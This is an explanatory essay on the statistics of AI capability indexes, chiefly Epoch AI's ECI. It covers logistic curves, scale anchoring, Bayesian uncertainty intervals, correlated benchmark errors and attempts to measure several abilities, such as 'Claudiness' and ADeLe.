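Epoch AI's *Methodology* page for the ECI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests AI models on writing machine-learning code for unusual datasets, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of the table extend Epoch AI's comparison to errors in the score.

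| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| ECI points added by scoring 55% instead of 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| ECI points added by scoring 95% instead of 90% | 9.3 | 3.6 |

At a score of y, the curve rises by αy(1−y) per point of capability, so an error of Δy in the score moves the capability estimate by about Δy/(αy(1−y)). Near 50%, a 5-percentage-point error moves the estimate by 0.05/(0.08 × 0.25) = 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and 0.05/(0.21 × 0.25) ≈ 1.0 on ARC-AGI.

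ARC-AGI distinguishes better than WeirdML between AI models with ECIs near 145, but it saturates sooner. Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The curves predict that a model at that level would score 99% on ARC-AGI and 84% on WeirdML.

According to Ho and colleagues, a benchmark's slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose every task has the same slope a, and the tasks' difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ω. The average of the tasks' curves is then close to a logistic curve with slope a/√(1 + 0.39a²ω²). If every WeirdML task had a slope of 0.21, a standard deviation of about 18 ECI points in difficulty would lower the benchmark's slope to 0.08.

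### How shared AI models link benchmarks

An AI model that takes two benchmarks has the same capability on both. Eliminating C from the two equations gives a relation between its scores y₁ and y₂:

logit(y₂) = (α₂/α₁) × logit(y₁) + α₂(D₁ − D₂)

If the theory is right, a plot of one benchmark's logit scores against the other's should be close to a straight line. Two AI models scored on both benchmarks are enough to determine the line, and any additional ones can be used to check whether it fits.

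In this invented example, both slopes are known to be 0.1. An old AI model scores 50% on test 1, and a new one scores 70% on test 2. A third model takes both tests and scores 90% on test 1 and 20% on test 2. The third model's capability is 22.0 points above the difficulty of test 1 and 13.9 points below that of test 2, so test 2 is 35.8 points harder. The old model's capability equals the difficulty of test 1, and the new model's is 8.5 points above the difficulty of test 2. The new model is therefore 44.3 points more capable than the old one, although the two never took the same test.

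If each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the estimated gap between the old and new AI models has a standard error of 4.3 capability points. About four fifths of the variance in that estimate comes from error in the linking AI model's scores. Using ten linking AI models with similar scores and independent errors would reduce the standard error to 2.2. Adding links would help much more than measuring the old and new AI models more precisely.

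An AI model tested on two benchmarks links them well only if it scores in the middle range on both. In data that Epoch AI published with an early version of the ECI, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM-8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition. On the logit scale, 1% and 2% are as far apart as 50% and 67%, so we can learn little from GPT-4's scores about how much harder the second test is. Linking these two benchmarks requires others of intermediate difficulty.

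New benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

Capability (C) and difficulty (D) enter the equation only through their difference, so adding 10 to every C and D changes no predicted score. Doubling every C and D and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the analyst has to choose both.

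Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so one unit of capability is one logit on WinoGrande. Their capability estimates of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the values are meaningless by themselves, but a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. On a given benchmark, a 10-point jump multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall) by e^(10α), which is 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. This multiplier is the same anywhere on the scale because Epoch AI uses a logistic curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

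### The first version of the scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, November 2025) fits the equation to 1,324 scores with 253 free parameters, or about one for every five scores. The parameters are a capability for each of 179 AI models and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks, minus two fixed by convention.

They used regularized least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores plus a penalty on large parameter values. Without the penalty, an AI model with perfect scores on every benchmark it took would get an infinite capability estimate.

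The paper checks the fit by repeatedly leaving out a tenth of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points. The paper's other fit statistics imply a typical miss of about 7 points on the scores used in the fit. A score on a 198-question test has a sampling error of only about 3 points, so much of the scatter probably comes from factors the equation leaves out, such as different harnesses and AI models' particular strengths.

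The paper's error bars show how far an estimate must move to raise the total loss (the quantity the fit minimizes) by 5%. They measure sensitivity and have no stated probability of containing the true value. They can be roughly compared with standard errors using ordinary least squares, where moving one parameter by z standard errors raises the sum of squared errors by a fraction z²/(n − p), with n the number of scores and p the number of parameters. Here n − p is 1,071, so a 5% rise corresponds to z = √(0.05 × 1,071), or about 7 standard errors.

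The bars are therefore more than three times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals would be. Their width also depends on irrelevant data. If Epoch AI added a thousand scores for other models on other benchmarks, the total loss would rise and GPT-4's bar would widen, even though the evidence about GPT-4 had not changed. The bars still help show which estimates are less certain than others in the same fit.

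### How much the choices matter

In their appendices, Ho and colleagues repeat the fit using other benchmarks instead of WinoGrande as the reference, and using two AI models to fix the scale instead. The estimates changed little. This is a weak test, because changing how the scale is fixed should only shift and stretch it. The small changes probably come from the penalty, whose effect depends on the units.

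Relaxing the entry rule to include AI models with fewer scores gave similar results with more outliers. Dropping random sets of benchmarks had a larger effect. Over 100 random selections, the 95% range for estimated capability growth was 0.43 to 0.64 units a year.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers inflate scores on the benchmarks they report. They compared two groups of benchmarks created in 2024 or later, nine with scores reported by at least one major developer and ten without. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported group, or about two months of progress. Random splits of the same benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate bias.

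Ho and colleagues checked the shape of the curve by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line predicted left-out scores about as well, with a mean squared error of 0.0095. But the two curves imply very different distances near the ceiling. On the straight line, going from 97% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 52%, while on the logistic curve it takes 14 times as much. We can't tell from the scores which curve is right, and an interval computed under either one leaves out this structural uncertainty.

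### The Bayesian version

The current ECI keeps the logistic curve but replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

A Bayesian fit needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed scores for any given values of the parameters. Epoch AI uses the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. If μ is the score that the curve predicts, then

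score ~ Beta(μk, (1−μ)k), with k = (1 − 4sᵦ²)/(4sᵦ²)

This choice of k gives the score a standard deviation of 2sᵦ√(μ(1−μ)), which equals sᵦ when the predicted score is 50% and shrinks as the predicted score approaches 0% or 100%. Each benchmark has its own sᵦ because some have noisier results than others. The Beta distribution excludes exactly 0 and 1, so Epoch AI first moves those scores to 0.001 and 0.999.

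The noise has the same form as sampling error, √(μ(1−μ)/n), with n = 1/(4sᵦ²). A benchmark with an sᵦ of 0.10 is therefore as noisy as a test with 25 independent questions, however many questions it actually has. Epoch AI's prior for the typical sᵦ is centered on 0.10, and the data can shift the estimate.

Such high noise is realistic. In the early ECI data from Epoch AI, Falcon-40B, Llama 2-13B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B all had an ECI of 104 or 105 but scored 25%, 34% and 66% on GSM-8K. Chance can't explain gaps that large on a test with 1,319 questions. On OTIS Mock AIME, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% without extended reasoning and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%, although their ECI values were within a point of each other.

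Epoch AI uses flat priors for capability and difficulty, from −50 to 50 on an internal scale. The fit doesn't use an AI model's release date, developer or training compute, so a smooth rise in the ECI over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption of steady progress. Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, so the estimates for a benchmark with few scores also draw on data from the other benchmarks, as in the hierarchical model for pooling reports.

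An AI model enters the index only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The index then uses all of its scores, including those near 0 or 1. This rule ensures that every AI model in the index has some results from the informative part of the curve. However, an AI model that scores above 90% on nearly everything is left out until testers run it on harder benchmarks.

A computer then draws 4,000 sets of plausible values, each containing a capability for every AI model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. An AI model's ECI is the average of its 4,000 capability values, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

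### What one score contributes

If the difficulty and slope are known, a single score determines capability with a standard error of about

2sᵦ/(αᵦ√(μ(1−μ)))

If sᵦ is 0.10 on both benchmarks in the earlier comparison, a score of 50% gives a standard error of 5.0 ECI points on WeirdML and 1.9 on ARC-AGI. A score of 95% gives standard errors of 11.5 and 4.4.

Independent scores combine as in a meta-analysis, each weighted by one over its squared standard error. Epoch AI says the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, and this formula can be used to estimate roughly how much. At a score of 50% and with equal noise, ARC-AGI counts 6.9 times as much as WeirdML. On the same benchmark, a score of 95% counts about a fifth as much as a score of 50%. Ten scores that each gave an estimate with a standard error of 5 points would together give one with a standard error of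 1.6 points, or a 90% interval of about 2.6 points either side.

In practice, the fit has to estimate difficulties and slopes from the same scores as capabilities, which adds uncertainty. Epoch AI notes that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the draws. Low scores on a benchmark, for example, could mean that the benchmark is hard or that the AI models are weak, and only the models' results on other benchmarks can show which.

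### Where the anchors' uncertainty goes

After the fit, Epoch AI rescales every draw so that the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, land exactly on 130 and 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)/(C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The anchors therefore have no uncertainty by construction, but the uncertainty about how capable they are hasn't gone away. It moves into the intervals of all the other AI models. Let t = (ECI − 130)/20 be an AI model's position between the anchors, with 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 for GPT-5. To a good approximation,

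error in ECI = own error − (1−t) × Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error − t × GPT-5's error

The table gives the resulting standard error if all three errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 ECI point.

| ECI | Standard error in ECI points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 |
| 126 (about GPT-4's level) | 1.6 |
| 140 | 1.2 |
| 150 (an AI model as capable as GPT-5) | 1.4 |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.2 |

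The error is smallest midway between the anchors and grows in both directions, so intervals for the late-2026 frontier are wider partly because it is so far above GPT-5. The real effect is probably smaller than in the table, since testers have run both anchors on many benchmarks and the anchors' errors should be below average. Interval width also depends on the amount of data. A table of record-setting models from Epoch AI, which probably predates the Bayesian fit, gives 90% intervals of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, both of which are between the anchors.

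The anchors' errors affect nearby AI models almost equally, so comparing two published intervals can be misleading. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Under the table's assumptions, treating their intervals as independent would give the 2-point gap a standard error of 3.0 and GPT-6 Astra a 74% chance of being ahead. But the anchors' errors nearly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the standard error is 1.4 and the chance is 92%. The direct comparison that Barry mentions avoids the mistake of assuming independence if the analyst calculates the share of draws in which one AI model is above the other.

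### Two scales built by economists

Two economics papers from late 2026 each introduce their own quality measure for AI models on the market instead of using the ECI.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, scored 733 versions of AI models using results from Artificial Analysis. That firm often revises its tests, and it has changed the scale of its combined index several times, with models' scores falling to between 56% and 88% of their old values. Zhang and colleagues treated a revised test as a new one if more than half of the models scored in two successive archived copies had changed scores and the median change was at least a point. Models with results on both versions link the old test to the new one. This gave them 40 tests, with a median of 17 per model.

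Their equation is linear in logits, with separate noise for each test. They set the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at zero and used the standard deviation of capability among priced AI models as the unit. The median posterior standard deviation, the Bayesian counterpart of a standard error, was 0.12. At the paper's estimate of 1.03 units of frontier growth a year, that is about six weeks of progress.

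Zhu also works in logits but fixes the scale by setting GPQA Diamond's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Zhu first fitted ten linking benchmarks alone, then held their difficulties and slopes constant while fitting the rest. This prevents recent benchmarks with few scores from distorting the link between old and new AI models, but any defect in the ten affects the whole scale.

Zhu couldn't use the Beta likelihood because, on 86% of the benchmarks, scores fall on a coarse grid and several AI models have exactly the same score. A fit without priors can then increase the likelihood without limit by shrinking a benchmark's noise toward zero. Epoch AI's priors make such tiny noise very improbable. Zhu instead assumed the same noise of 0.449 logits for every score.

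| Scale | Noise around the curve | Zero and unit fixed by | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Equal for all scores, in percentage points | WinoGrande: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Shift that raises the loss by 5% |
| Current ECI | Separate for each benchmark, smaller near 0% and 100% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 | 90% credible interval |
| Zhang and colleagues | Separate for each test, in logits | GPT-4o = 0, standard deviation = 1 | Posterior standard deviation, median 0.12 |
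| Zhu | Equal for all scores, in logits | GPQA Diamond: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Standard error, median 0.135 |

The medians of 0.12 and 0.135 are not directly comparable because they are in different units. Zhu's median, 0.135, is in logits on GPQA Diamond and equals about 2 percentage points near a score of 80%.

Zhu found the smallest standard errors among the most capable AI models, despite expecting saturation to make them the hardest to measure. The median standard error fell from 0.187 for the least capable fifth to 0.084 for the most capable fifth, mainly because testers run frontier AI models on more benchmarks. Capability alone explained 13% of the variation in the standard errors, and adding the number of scores raised this to 69%.

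The assumption of equal noise also contributes to this result. It gives scores of 99% and 50% equal weight as evidence of capability, whereas the ECI's likelihood gives the 99% score about a twenty-fifth as much weight as the 50% score. Zhu acknowledges that the equation can't detect saturation and uses a separate measure for it. More testing makes the estimate of the frontier's position more precise, but probably by less than Zhu's standard errors suggest.

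The ranking of AI models depends much less on these choices. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 AI models.

### What the intervals leave out

Errors distort the scale when they affect some AI models more than others. Some errors that affect every model are harmless because they change only the benchmark's estimated difficulty. For example, if a benchmark's questions happen to be unusually hard, its estimated difficulty rises but the models' estimated capabilities don't change.

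Zhu tested whether AI models released in different years get equal scores on the linking benchmarks when their estimated capability is equal. Of the nine benchmarks with enough data, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and WeirdML passed, while MMLU, GSM-8K, HellaSwag, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, WinoGrande and GPQA Diamond failed. GPQA Diamond defines Zhu's scale, and WinoGrande was the reference for the first version of Epoch AI's scale. Leaks of test questions into training data would produce this pattern, but AI models from different years also differ in other ways.

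The ECI equation has no term for the harness or for who reported the score. If harness effects vary at random, they increase the estimated noise of the benchmark, and the intervals widen as they should. A consistent advantage doesn't widen them. If all of one AI model's scores were 0.3 logits too high, about the gap between Google's and outsiders' MMLU scores for Gemini, its ECI would be 3 points too high on benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, and its interval would be no wider. Epoch AI lists infrastructure for like-for-like evaluations as future work.

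The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the equation and the choice of benchmarks. They treat an AI model's errors on different benchmarks as independent, although errors on tests of similar skills tend to be correlated. Epoch AI notes that an AI model's ECI can change even when it has no new results, because each update refits the equation to all the data.

A different mix of benchmarks could reverse the order at the top. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, but Lee scores it lower on software engineering benchmarks alone, at 164 against 167. A high ECI doesn't guarantee good results on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

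## Correlated benchmarks and more than one ability

The ECI's uncertainty intervals get narrower as an AI model takes more benchmarks, because the calculation treats the model's errors on different benchmarks as independent. An error is the gap between the model's actual score and the score predicted from its capability. A model that does better than predicted on one coding test will probably do so on the next one too, so the second test adds less information than the first.

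Suppose n benchmarks each give an estimate of capability with error variance v, and any two of the errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is

(v/n) × (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With independent errors it would be v/n. The n benchmarks are therefore worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

Twenty benchmarks whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as about 3 independent ones (20/6.7). The table gives other cases, including 59 benchmarks, the number in the ECI.

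| Benchmarks | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps after the first few. In the earlier example of ten scores, each with a standard error of 5 ECI points, a correlation of 0.3 raises the combined standard error from 1.6 to 3.0 and widens the 90% interval from ±2.6 to about ±5 points.

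### Correlated scores and correlated errors

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors, which is much harder to measure than the correlation between scores. Scores on two benchmarks correlate whenever some AI models are more capable than others, even if the errors are independent.

For example, if two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1 logits per ECI point and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, their logit scores correlate at 0.80 among AI models whose capabilities have a standard deviation of 10 ECI points. Among more similar models, with a standard deviation of 2 points, they correlate at only 0.14.

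Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between the benchmarks in its hub, using only benchmarks that share at least five AI models with each of the others. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (such as two coding tests) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend heavily on the range of models tested. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which almost any test would rank in a similar order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024.

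The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 gives a rough estimate of ρ. Suppose rank correlations behave like ordinary ones and general capability accounts for 0.68 of the variance on every benchmark. The remaining 0.32 is error, and benchmarks in the same category have 0.11 of the variance (0.79 − 0.68) as shared error. Their errors then correlate at 0.11/0.32, or about 0.34, so five coding benchmarks count as about two independent ones.

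This method can't detect an error that affects all of an AI model's scores. If a developer tunes its model for benchmarks in general, every score rises, and the correlations look the same as they would if the model were more capable.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at errors more directly, using 19 AI models with scores on each of five benchmarks. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90% of the variance, and 77% after he removed the effect of release date.

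Krakauer then subtracted the first component and correlated what was left. MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated with GPQA Diamond at +0.59, and GSM-8K correlated with the coding test HumanEval at +0.53. GSM-8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. He interprets the positive pairs as groups of related skills, one for reasoning and one for carrying out procedures.

After subtracting the first component, the average correlation between the benchmarks' leftover scores was −0.24, which is close to what the subtraction alone would produce. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each AI model's five leftovers add up to about zero, which forces an average correlation near −1/4. The pairs with positive correlations are better evidence of more than one ability, although with 19 AI models the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.59 is roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

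Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among AI models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, and suggests that AI models are becoming more specialized. But the later group has only four models, and the general component would also be weaker among similarly capable models even without any specialization, as in the example above.

### Splitting a benchmark in two

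A skill's weight in a capability scale also depends on how many benchmarks the test makers divide it into. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in their scale, although the questions and answers would be the same.

Suppose an AI model's score on test A implies a capability of 150 and its score on test B implies 140, each with a standard error of 5. The combined estimate is 145, with a standard error of 3.5. If test B is split into two tests that each imply 140 with the same standard error, the combined estimate falls to 143.3 and its standard error to 2.9. The new estimate is closer to B's and looks more precise, even though no data were added.

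Halving a test adds little noise to each half's score and so barely reduces its weight, because most of the noise in capability scales doesn't come from the limited number of questions. For example, if a 1,000-question test has a total noise of 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, the center of Epoch AI's prior, sampling error accounts for only 2.5% of the variance. Each half therefore keeps about 98% of the original test's weight.

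Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, for example, treats FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as two benchmarks. That may be reasonable, because the two parts differ greatly in difficulty, but it counts research-style mathematics twice.

### Putting the dependence into the statistical model

One remedy is to fit the scale to individual answers instead of averages. The likelihood is then a product over questions, regardless of which benchmark each belongs to. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions and GPQA Diamond 198, so MMLU would get roughly 70 times as much weight if the questions were equally informative. Results for individual questions are also unavailable for many benchmarks.

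A second remedy is to group benchmarks into families, such as coding or mathematics, and give each AI model a separate strength in each family:

expected score = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ + Fₘ,f − Dᵦ))

Fₘ,f ~ Normal(0, κ²)

Here Fₘ,f is how much better or worse AI model m is on family f than its general capability C predicts. All of the model's scores in that family share this term. If each benchmark adds an independent error with variance s², in capability units, the total errors on two benchmarks in the family have correlation κ²/(κ² + s²). The error in a family's average over k benchmarks has variance κ² + s²/k, so adding more coding benchmarks, for example, reduces only the s²/k term.

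With κ = 2.7 and s = 4.2, for example, a single benchmark has a standard error of 5 points, and the correlation within a family is 0.3. Ten benchmarks from one family give a standard error of 3.0, while ten from ten different families give 1.6. An evaluator who can afford one more benchmark should therefore choose one from a family that the AI model hasn't attempted.

The third remedy is to estimate the correlations between errors and use them to set the weights. If the two halves of test B have perfectly correlated errors, each half gets half the weight of test A, and the estimate returns to 145. However, 59 benchmarks form 1,711 pairs, and many pairs have few AI models in common, so analysts can't estimate every correlation separately. They would have to assume a simpler pattern, such as one correlation within families and another between them.

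The current ECI uses none of these remedies, since Epoch AI's equations have no term for families or correlated errors.

### Claudiness

Fₘ,f in the equation above could also be described as a separate ability. Correlated errors and multiple abilities are therefore two descriptions of the same pattern. The second is more useful when the analyst wants to measure the extra abilities rather than just allow for them.

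Epoch AI looked for a second ability in the data behind the ECI. It took benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores, converted the scores to logits, filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar cases, and applied principal component analysis. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive, which is the pattern a general capability would produce.

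The second component gave high scores to AI models that do well at office tasks and at operating a computer but badly at video understanding, visual physics and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five AI models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". It was only slightly larger than the second component of random data of the same shape. Some of the patterns may also come from missing scores that were filled in using other scores.

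Later data support part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates AI models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in one field. An AI model with a math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on math benchmarks as a typical AI model with a general ECI of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude score higher on software engineering than on the general index, and lower on math. The math gap may be closing, since the math ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general ECIs.

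Domain versions can't show whether AI is improving faster at math than at coding. If math ability grew twice as fast as general capability, the general fit would give math benchmarks steeper slopes, and dividing by those slopes would remove the difference. Epoch AI therefore warns against using domain versions to compare fields over the long term, though a one-off jump would still be visible.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, AI models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a general trend would be more fragile in the contingent one, because it would depend on developers continuing to invest in every skill. Epoch AI regards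 Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

### Three attempts to measure several abilities

A four-axis alternative to the ECI, published in September 2026, gives every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark four weights that determine how much each ability counts. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The test-takers include groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, because most people do well on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and badly on GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite.

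The statistical model identified four abilities: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as software repair), and older question answering. It predicted left-out scores far better than a version with one ability. Part of that gain must come from including people's scores, so it doesn't show how many abilities are needed to explain the AI models' scores alone. The index also counts subsets of GPQA as separate benchmarks, so overlapping questions may have helped create the separate science ability.

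Only about 6% of the table had scores, an average of about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of abilities. The analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and that each new version in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The second assumption also matters for trends because it builds some expected progress into the scale, which the ECI's priors do not.

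Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had far more complete data: the answers of more than 4,000 open AI models to individual questions from six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six structures, including a single ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, and a general ability plus one specific to each benchmark. They preferred the last of these, in which the chance of a correct answer is

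σ(a₀g + aᵦsᵦ − d)

Here g is the general ability, sᵦ is the ability specific to benchmark b, d is the question's difficulty, and a₀ and aᵦ are weights. This structure predicted which held-out answers were correct better than a single ability did, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A version that let the specific abilities correlate fitted the correlations between questions slightly better but predicted worse, with an AUC of 0.77.

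The general ability rose reliably with model size. The ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, depended mostly on how developers had tuned the model. Some pairs of questions still had related errors under all six structures, so Hardy and colleagues didn't fully solve the problem of dependence.

They also ranked the AI models by general ability alone, after adjusting for differences such as who submitted them. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one AI model from the top 1% remained in the top 1%. The choice of structure therefore matters little for broad comparisons but a lot for identifying the best AI model, which is what determines a frontier series. The leaderboard has many variants of a few open models, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading commercial models.

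ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, defines abilities in advance rather than deriving them from benchmark scores. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Written descriptions define the levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. An AI model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale.

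The ADeLe Team criticizes ordinary aggregate scores because they depend on an arbitrary choice of tasks. On its scales, adding easy questions should make an estimate more precise without moving it much, and adding new AI models doesn't change the scores of old ones. Across the 21 AI models scored so far, scores improved over time on every group of scales. Knowledge scores mostly rose with model size, while reasoning scores also improved with longer reasoning. However, no question has a rating above 5, so ADeLe measures the best AI models on questions that are easy for them. It covers only text and has no Claude models, so it can't test for Claudiness.

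### The case for a single number

A single capability number predicts most scores well. In the first version of Epoch AI's scale, that number explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

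There is also too little data to estimate many abilities. With K abilities, the number of free parameters for M AI models and B benchmarks is

MK + B(K + 1) − K(K + 1)

The last term covers the ways to shift, stretch or rotate the abilities without changing any prediction. For Ho and colleagues' data, one ability requires 253 parameters, which leaves about five scores per parameter. Two abilities would require 466 parameters, with 2.8 scores each, and four would require 886, with 1.5 each. With so few scores per parameter, the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions, as it did for the four-axis index.

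Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 AI models on the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks and tested both approaches on the complete results. One component explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

They then used AI models' answers to a small number of questions, chosen to be informative, to predict the models' scores on tasks they had not yet attempted. With 16 questions, a statistical model with three abilities was about as accurate as one with a single ability. With 128, the three-ability model had a smaller average error on every task. Modeling more abilities therefore helps when there is enough data about each AI model, but a new release with a handful of published scores rarely has enough. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models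 and long agentic tasks, where specialization may matter most, out of the main analysis.

A single number is reasonable for ranking AI models that are far apart in ability, or for following broad progress over years. It is less reliable for comparing two leading AI models with different strengths. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized AI model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

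### How the mix of benchmarks changes the average

When AI models have more than one ability, a single score is a weighted average of those abilities, and the mix of benchmarks determines the weights. Suppose model X has a coding ability of 150 and a math ability of 140, and model Y has 144 and 148. With three coding benchmarks for every math benchmark, X leads 147.5 to 145. With the proportions reversed, Y leads 147 to 142.5. Both results are valid, but the first mostly reflects coding ability and the second mostly reflects math ability.

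A change in the mix of benchmarks over time can also look like faster progress. In this invented example, coding and math both improve by 10 points in the first year. After that, coding improves by 14 points a year and math by 6, while testers gradually replace math benchmarks with coding ones.

| Year | Coding | Math | Average with an equal mix | Share of coding benchmarks | Average with the changing mix |
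|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 50% | 130 |
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 50% | 140 |
| 2 | 154 | 146 | 150 | 75% | 152 |
| 3 | 168 | 152 | 160 | 100% | 168 |

With an equal mix, the average rises by 10 points a year. With the changing mix, it rises by 10, 12 and then 16 points. Someone who cares only about coding could fairly call this acceleration, but someone who cares about both skills equally could not. The ECI would absorb part of this effect by adjusting the difficulties and slopes of its benchmarks, but one capability number can't track two abilities whose relative growth rates change.

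The mix of abilities the ECI measures can change even if nobody adds or removes a benchmark, because the index gives less weight to scores near 100%. Once the leading AI models get nearly everything right on the math tests, the index depends more on the tests they still find hard. An average with fixed weights would avoid this, but further progress in math would barely raise it once scores on the math tests were near 100%.

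Adding many benchmarks at once can suddenly change the mix of benchmarks in an index. Epoch AI used 34 extra benchmarks to build its cybersecurity index. If it had added them to the 59 in the general index, more than a third of the benchmarks would have been about cybersecurity. It fitted them separately, so they don't affect the general ECI.

An analyst can check how much the mix of benchmarks affects the trend by fixing the weight of each benchmark family in advance, then recalculating the trend with several sets of weights. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks, which is a less demanding test because random removal leaves the balance between skills unchanged on average. Dropping all the coding benchmarks, and then all the math benchmarks, would show how much the trend depends on each.

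## Measuring capability in human working time

A score of 150 on the ECI means that an AI model is about as capable as GPT-5 only because Epoch AI chose that number for GPT-5. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a unit that has meaning outside the index. It is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

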